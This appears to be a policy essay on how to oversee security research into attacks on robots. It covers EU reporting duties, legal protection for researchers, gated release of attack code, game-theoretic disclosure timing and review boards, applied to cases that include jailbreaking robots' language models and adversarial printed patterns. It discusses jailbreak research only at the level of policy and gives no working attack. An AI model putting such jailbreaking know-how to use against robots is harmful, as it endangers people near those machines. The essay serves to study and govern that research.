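Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and fuller details within 72 hours. A final report on the flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users.

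The act covers most of the robots in this debate if they are sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. These include vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers, humanoids and ordinary consumer drones. It also covers older models and the cloud services a robot needs to work. It excludes cars, certified aircraft and medical devices (including surgical robots), which have their own rules. Products made exclusively for defence are also excluded, but a patrol robot sold to both armies and private security firms is probably covered.

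The European reporting duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw, so a researcher's discovery alone does not trigger it. If the German group reports the cloud flaw and nobody has exploited it, the maker doesn't have to tell the authorities, though anyone may do so voluntarily. On the public evidence, the Shark and Vision 60 flaws wouldn't have triggered the duty, but the hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums might have if the act had applied to them. In this respect, the European duty is much narrower than China's, which covers flaws that nobody has exploited.

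The act's more important requirements begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide a contact for reports of flaws, follow a policy on coordinated disclosure, and fix flaws without delay. These duties will last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A company selling a new robot in the EU could then no longer turn away reports, as the exoskeleton maker did, unless its product fell under another law, such as the one on medical devices.

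Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the provisions on fines also start in December 2027, so the reporting duty has less force until then. The later duties could do more for owners than any check on researchers, because makers have caused so many of the delays in repairing robots. But these duties can't help owners if the maker has closed.

It isn't clear how the act treats attacks on a robot's AI. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a jailbreak could fit. A printed pattern that confuses a camera is harder to fit under that definition. Even if both count, an order to repair a flaw "without delay" achieves little when nobody knows how to repair it completely.

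### Legal protection for researchers

Many of these checks rely on researchers coming forward, which they may not do if they fear a lawsuit. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing that aims to find or fix a security flaw and is designed to avoid harm. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

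American copyright law also has an exemption for researchers who get past a product's digital locks to study its security. In 2024 the government refused to add a similar exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that the main obstacle to this research was companies' control of their own online services, not copyright law.

Researchers who study jailbreaks may lose access to the model they are testing, because a company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use. If the robot depends on an online model, this could end the research immediately. A policy that protects work on "security flaws" may also leave researchers unsure whether a robot obeying a harmful command counts as one. The German group would be wise to get written permission from both the robot maker and the model's supplier, but either could refuse.

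Legal protection for security researchers varies across Europe. Germany's Justice Ministry proposed an exemption for them in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed days later and the proposal lapsed. Belgium has protected researchers since 2023, provided that they act without intent to harm, do no more than they need to, promptly report what they find, and don't publish the flaw without the national cybersecurity centre's agreement. This is the strongest check on publication among the examples here, and it works by offering researchers legal protection in return. It would work badly if the centre kept a flaw secret while the manufacturer failed to fix it.

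The law matters most for attacks that reach other people's machines. The group can usually test robots it owns with little legal risk, but checking the cloud flaw might expose strangers' vacuum cleaners, as the owner of the DJI vacuum discovered. A printed pattern involves no break-in, so an independent researcher who designs one at home and posts it online needs no legal protection, and probably no ethics board, funder or conference reviewer will check the work.

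## What kind of oversight would fit, if any?

Governments, funders and publishers could go further than existing checks. The table lists seven possible forms of oversight, from lightest to heaviest.

| Option | Who decides | What triggers it | What happens to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger duties on manufacturers | Product regulators | A report of a flaw | The researcher publishes as now |
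| Mandatory coordinated disclosure | Lawmakers, who set the deadline | A flaw in a product | It waits for a fix or the deadline |
| Gated release | The researchers | Code or objects that others could reuse | It appears, but only approved people get the code |
| Risk assessment | A funder, journal or conference | A grant application or submission | It appears with an assessment, perhaps after changes |
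| Review board | A panel of experts | Signs of unusually high risk | The panel clears, changes, delays or refuses it |
| Licensing | A government agency | Work of a listed kind | It appears only if the licence allows |
| Funding ban | Government funders | A forbidden kind of project | Publicly funded researchers never write it |

### Duties on makers and deadlines for researchers

Stronger duties on manufacturers to handle vulnerability reports and maintain old robots would leave researchers as free as they are now. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will take this approach from December 2027. Manufacturers would bear the cost and probably pass some of it on to buyers. The approach fails when the manufacturer has gone out of business or nobody knows how to fix the vulnerability.

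Mandatory coordinated disclosure would also bind the researcher, replacing the customary deadline with a legal one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an economic model in which the best deadline is long enough for a repair but short enough to make the maker hurry. It lists three conditions for the idea to work: attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can repair it before attackers find it, and owners install the update before attackers can use it to work out an exploit.

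Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for this kind of race. Commey devised it for the release of AI models, but it works for flaws too. Suppose the maker finishes a repair at a rate of *μ* per month and attackers find the flaw at a rate of *r* per month. The chance that the repair comes before both the attackers' discovery and a deadline of *T* months is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+r}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+r)T}\right)$$

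The fraction is the maker's chance of beating the attackers if there is no deadline. The expression in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline. The figures in the table are for a maker that takes three months on average.

| Average time until attackers find the flaw | Repair in time, 3-month deadline | Repair in time, 6-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 months | 62% | 83% |
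| 10 months | 56% | 71% |
| 2 months | 37% | 40% |
| 2 weeks | 14% | 14% |

Doubling the deadline helps considerably if attackers are slow, but barely helps if they are fast. (The formula doesn't account for the chance that a deadline might make the maker work faster.) So no single legal deadline will suit both a rare industrial robot and a popular vacuum cleaner. The law could let a national coordinator adjust the deadline, but a slow maker could then stall by asking for more time.

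A duty to disclose also works only if someone can receive the report. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers have no safe way to tell AI developers about a jailbreak that could help someone make, say, a biological weapon, unless they join a bounty programme. Some researchers can't get into one, and others won't join because they would have to stay silent permanently. If large AI companies have this gap, a small robot maker that rents its language model probably has it too.

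Penalties for researchers could backfire. In 2018, more than fifty experts warned in an open letter that fear of legal retaliation encourages people to publish flaws anonymously instead of telling the maker (reported in CircleID's *Experts Urge Support for Security Researchers, Call a Stop to Intimidation Efforts*). The letter concerned threats from companies, but a fine for a late or incomplete report could have the same effect.

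### Publishing the paper but not the code

Many security researchers regard openness as the default. They distrust "security by obscurity", relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, because the protection disappears once somebody finds out. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) draws lessons for AI from the security field's experience, but finds that modern AI systems raise problems that other security-critical systems don't.

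*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, defends the open release of a collection of jailbreaks. It argues that most of the attack code was already public and that developers can train their models to resist the examples. The researchers also showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it. These are good reasons for collecting known attacks in one place, but they are weaker for releasing a new attack that does something the old ones couldn't, because its code isn't already public.

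Gated release is a compromise for such cases, and MLCommons used it for its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues recommend considering the severity and scale of the harm, whether the attack transfers to other systems, and whether developers can fix the flaw it exploits. They also suggest timestamped submissions and confidential appendices, which would let researchers claim credit for a discovery without publishing all of it.

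The MLCommons team also decided not to publish each model's results for particular kinds of harm until it can state the margin of error. The same rule would suit a paper that ranks robots by how readily they obey a stranger. Attackers could use such a ranking to choose a target, and an inaccurate ranking would also unfairly damage a company.

Gating access to the code also has drawbacks. Somebody has to check applicants and keep the code secure, and outsiders find it harder to verify the results. Gating fails if the code leaks or if an AI agent can rebuild it from the paper.

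### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt and colleagues use game theory to estimate how much a head start helps defenders. In their game, an AI company chooses how long defenders have access to a new model before it is released to everyone. A defender and an attacker then race to find flaws. Each step succeeds with some probability *p* per week, so it takes 1/*p* weeks on average, and each side's average total time is the sum of the averages for its steps.

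When both sides use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker is estimated to need an average of about 7 weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, and the defender about 10 weeks to find the same flaw and write, test and ship a fix. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs almost 12 weeks on average and the defender usually finishes first. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for the defender in this case is 168 days, which would make attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with immediate public release.

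These numbers are rough. Landolt and colleagues got the success rates by asking five simulated experts, all running on the same AI model, to interpret test results. They also treat the defenders as a single player who never leaks anything. The reasoning still applies to a general algorithm for jailbreaking robots (Case C), which researchers could give to robot makers some months before anyone else.

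Commey's model is a reason to be careful about who gets that early copy, because withholding something delays only the people who have no other way to get it. An intelligence service could probably write its own jailbreak algorithm, while a small robot maker that the researchers left off their list would have to wait. Commey compared four ways of releasing an AI model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each way was best under some of them. Tight control by the developer was best in 18% of the combinations, but this share ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions. Researchers planning to give some makers a head start would therefore need to know how quickly those makers can use it and how many of the vulnerable robots they made.

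### A roadmap for roboticists

Righetti and Boulanin, writing in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, propose a four-part roadmap that begins with education. They want universities to teach dual-use risk and security within core robotics courses, for example when students design a robot for a particular job, because separate ethics classes can seem unrelated to engineering.

They also want to reward risk assessment. Funders could require it, and journals could treat a serious assessment as a scientific contribution in its own right. Prizes would be easier to introduce because they need little bureaucracy and no field-wide agreement.

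A third part of the roadmap would limit the spread of high-risk material. Preprint servers and conferences could screen robotics papers, as two preprint servers for biology and medicine already screen for dangers to health and security. Websites that host code could ask people who they are and why they want a risky program, as companies that make DNA to order do. Low-risk work would need no screening, and work in an "unacceptable" category would be barred from mainstream venues.

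Finally, roboticists would agree on red lines, meaning uses of robots that they reject. Several manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, have already called for regulations on weaponising general-purpose robots. Researchers could write these red lines into their software licences and deny updates to anyone who crosses them. Righetti and Boulanin admit that such terms might not hold up well in law, but point out that they can apply in every country.

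Righetti and Boulanin describe their aim as "a fundamental cultural shift in research practices" more than new regulation or paperwork. That description fits the education and prizes well, but it fits screening and gating less well, because somebody has to do the checking even if no law requires it. They also recognise that companies or governments could misuse the process to close off research, and want clear rules to prevent this.

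The roadmap is mostly about useful robot technology that someone could turn into a weapon, so parts of it need to change for research on attacks. Education is valuable either way, because engineers who understand attacks build safer robots. But someone screening an attack paper would need to know whether the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, which they wouldn't have to ask when screening flight software.

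### What should an assessment ask?

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, offers five criteria for reviewing research that people could misuse:

- how much harm it could do
- how soon the harm could happen
- how easily someone could obtain the knowledge
- how much skill they would need
- whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse

The criterion about noticing misuse is especially useful for robots, since someone who watches a family through a vacuum cleaner's camera may never get caught. But reviewers couldn't simply add up scores, because "high" on Hagendorff's scale means more danger for the amount of harm and how soon it could happen, but less danger for access and skill, where it means the knowledge is hard to get and use. For robot attacks, the main criteria should also include whether a fix exists. That isn't one of Hagendorff's five, although Hagendorff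 lists possible responses to the harm among further questions.

An assessment requires little beyond the time of researchers and reviewers. Its weakness, as Hagendorff notes, is that researchers may play down risks to get published. Even honest assessments may change little, since Happe and Cito examined papers on AI hacking agents and found that few reported a concrete step against misuse.

Computer scientists have argued about how far a review should go since at least 2018, when Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* set out two positions. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted researchers to publish potentially harmful work but discuss ways to reduce the harm. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre, a security analyst, thought researchers shouldn't publish such work in rare cases. A compulsory risk assessment follows Hecht's approach. A board with the power to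 refuse a paper makes sense only if such cases exist in robotics and the board can recognise them.

### One bold researcher or one cautious reviewer

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how well-meaning people can end up publishing too much. Suppose several researchers independently find the same attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each judges the matter honestly but imperfectly. If the chance that any one of them wrongly decides to publish is *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* researchers does so is

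$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In one example, the harm from publishing is as large as the typical error in people's judgement, which gives each researcher about a 16% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 58% with five researchers and 97% with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic researcher's judgement determines whether the work is published.

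Giving each reviewer a veto creates the reverse problem. If publication would do as much good as it did harm in the first example, and any one of five reviewers can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. If a majority decides instead, the chance of a mistake falls to about 3% in both this example and the first. This is a strong argument for letting a review board decide by majority vote rather than requiring every member's approval.

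The figure of 3% holds only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. Five security researchers who all admire a clever attack might make the same mistake, and so might five officials who all fear blame for an injury. A board would do better with both researchers and officials, along with someone who represents robot owners.

Researchers can also restrain themselves without a board. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they ask whether most of the people able to publish would choose to do so. Researchers can do this without circulating a dangerous method for discussion, but they have to make a fair guess at what others think. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who acted alone, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, have sometimes done a lot of good. The researcher who published the Shark flaw is a more modest example, because a rule that gave the manufacturer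 a vote might have left owners exposed for longer.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions catch many such mistakes. For example, a promising drug has to pass many safety tests after one optimistic scientist proposes it. He thinks people should worry most about rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. An attack that spreads between humanoids could meet all three descriptions, unlike an ordinary flaw in a vacuum cleaner.

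### Licences and funding bans

A licensing agency could require researchers to get permission for certain experiments or papers. Criminals wouldn't apply for it, and the requirement would be hardest on independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in robots. Hagendorff warns that mandatory registration can drive research into secrecy and that export controls can create black markets.

A funding ban is simpler to administer, but it would mostly stop university research. Armed forces could continue theirs unless the ban also covered defence funding. A ban would also obstruct work on protection, because researchers have to attack a defence to find out whether it works. Hagendorff considers limits on basic machine learning research misguided because its methods have so many uses, and thinks only very specific kinds of applied research could reasonably be restricted.

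### The four cases under each option

| Option | Case A: one flaw, responsive maker | Case B: flaw that spreads by radio | Case C: jailbreak algorithm | Case D: confusing object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers | Maker repairs, researcher publishes | Same, but more urgent | Unclear who must repair | No complete repair to order |
| Mandatory disclosure | Publish at the fix or deadline | Publish at the deadline, even if many robots lack the update | Unclear whom to tell | Unclear whom to tell |
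| Gated release | Publish everything after the fix | Warn early, release code after most robots have the update | Publish results, share code with makers | Publish failure rates, share the pattern with developers |
| Risk assessment | Short form, then publish | Plan the tests and the timing | Justify releasing the code | Justify showing the pattern |
| Review board | No review | Review before testing the spread | Review if it defeats protection in use | Review if it can steer robots |
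| Licensing | Repair may wait for a licence | Same, with greater danger from delay | Universities apply, criminals don't | Anyone with a printer can ignore it |
| Funding ban | Security firms carry on | Security firms carry on | Much university work stops | Much university work stops |

In Case A, the result is much the same under every option from duties on makers to a review board. The maker repairs the flaw and the researcher publishes. Licensing could delay the repair, and a funding ban could keep the flaw from being found. Neither would make owners much safer, because a complete repair already removes the danger.

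The disagreement in Case B is about timing. A legal deadline expires on a fixed day, even if half the robots still lack the update and could pass the attack on. Gated release lets researchers warn owners that day and withhold the code for longer. A review board could act earlier by asking whether the team needs to demonstrate the spread at all. Gated release works only if researchers know how many robots have the update, so it would help if regulators required makers to publish that number.

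In Case C, the two lightest options achieve little because no single company is clearly responsible for fixing the weakness. Gated release avoids this problem by giving every company involved the algorithm to test, but it still leaves the decision to the researchers, who may be too optimistic about their own work. That matters little for an algorithm like RoboPAIR, which added little beyond simple rewording, but it would matter more for one that defeated a safeguard in robots working near people. In that case, a board's second opinion could be worth the delay.

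For a confusing object (Case D), the options differ on whether the paper may include a usable picture of it. Duties on makers would allow the picture, while gated release would limit it to developers who need it. A board would probably allow publication of today's patterns, because they mostly make robots fail at a task. It would be less likely to allow publication of an object that reliably steered a robot's arm towards people, especially if retraining gave only partial protection.

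### What should trigger a review?

A trigger for review has to avoid two earlier mistakes. The controls on intrusion software described techniques that defenders also use, and the American biology policy combined vague definitions with severe penalties. Plausible triggers include the scale of harm an attack could cause, its ability to spread without human help, the lack of a fix, and how easily it can be reused, but each covers the wrong projects if used alone.

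For officials judging the scale of an attack, the number of people it could seriously injure before anyone stopped it is a better measure than the number of robots it could reach, though harder to estimate. Hundreds of thousands of Shark vacuums responded to one researcher's probe, but a robot vacuum is unlikely to injure anyone seriously.

The clearest test is whether an attack spreads by itself, because researchers usually know whether they are trying to build something that copies itself. Whether a fix exists is a less clear test, since a maker can always promise one soon. If used alone, this second test would also cover attacks as minor as a patterned ball that makes a robot drop things.

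Ease of reuse has the opposite problem, because it would cover working code for almost any flaw, even one the maker has already repaired. It would therefore repeat much of the trouble with intrusion software. This test should apply to what the team plans to release, not to the research itself, because the form of release affects who can use an attack, as Shevlane and Dafoe argue.

Combining the tests would produce a much narrower rule. A team would seek review before release if its attack could seriously injure many people, either spreads by itself or has no effective fix, and would be usable by someone with little skill once released as planned. The Shark flaw and today's printed patterns would fail the injury test. RoboPAIR would probably have fallen outside the rule in 2024. A working program that spread between humanoids would be covered if most of them lacked the update. The team could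 avoid review by withholding the program, so the rule would give researchers a reason to choose gated release even without a law requiring it.

Experiments with attacks that spread need review before they start, because the test itself could get out of control. For other attacks, the review can wait until the team knows what it has found.

The threshold for injury should apply regardless of likelihood. Righetti and Boulanin give an example risk matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity, each on a scale of one to three. An unlikely disaster scores only 3 out of 9, which under their key may require no action. Armstrong's argument suggests that rare disasters do require action, because ordinary institutions handle them worst.

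A rule this narrow might produce only a few cases a year, so one shared panel would learn faster than many local committees. The panel would need a short deadline, and researchers could publish if they had heard nothing by then. They should never have to wait for the panel before reporting privately to manufacturers.

### What publication rules can't reach

National rules only partly solve the problem of a researcher who publishes what others would withhold. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone follows their own country's law, the country with the most favourable view of publication decides for the rest. A researcher outside Europe can post a paper that a European board has refused, and attackers in Europe can read it.

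Many researchers would also object to asking permission. Hagendorff cites a survey of mathematicians on whether they would publish a way to break encryption. A typical respondent said they would post it online at once: "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do." Conferences and code-hosting websites can influence people in many countries, but only those who want to use their services.

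A government can enforce legal duties on foreign manufacturers more easily than on foreign researchers, because it can keep a company's robots off its market. It has no similar power over a researcher who sells nothing there.

An attacker who uses an AI model to find a flaw may never publish it, so publication rules would not apply. AI also lets more people make the same discovery, which makes it more likely that one of them will publish it and that a criminal already knows the attack. Persuading any one researcher to stay silent therefore does less good.

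Governments could control the AI models instead, but that has limits too. SC Media reported that security experts who objected to the June 2026 order against Anthropic named Kimi 2.7, an openly available Chinese model, among those with similar abilities. Restricting only American models could therefore delay American robot makers more than attackers willing to use a Chinese one.

Robot makers could benefit more from early access to new AI models, if they have the staff to use it. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. A small lawnmower company would probably need outside help to do anything similar.

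In their game, how quickly defenders wrote and tested fixes affected the outcome more than any of the attacker's abilities did. Publicly funded places where small makers can test updates quickly and safely might therefore protect more owners than a licensing office would. They would also help against attackers who had never read the published research.
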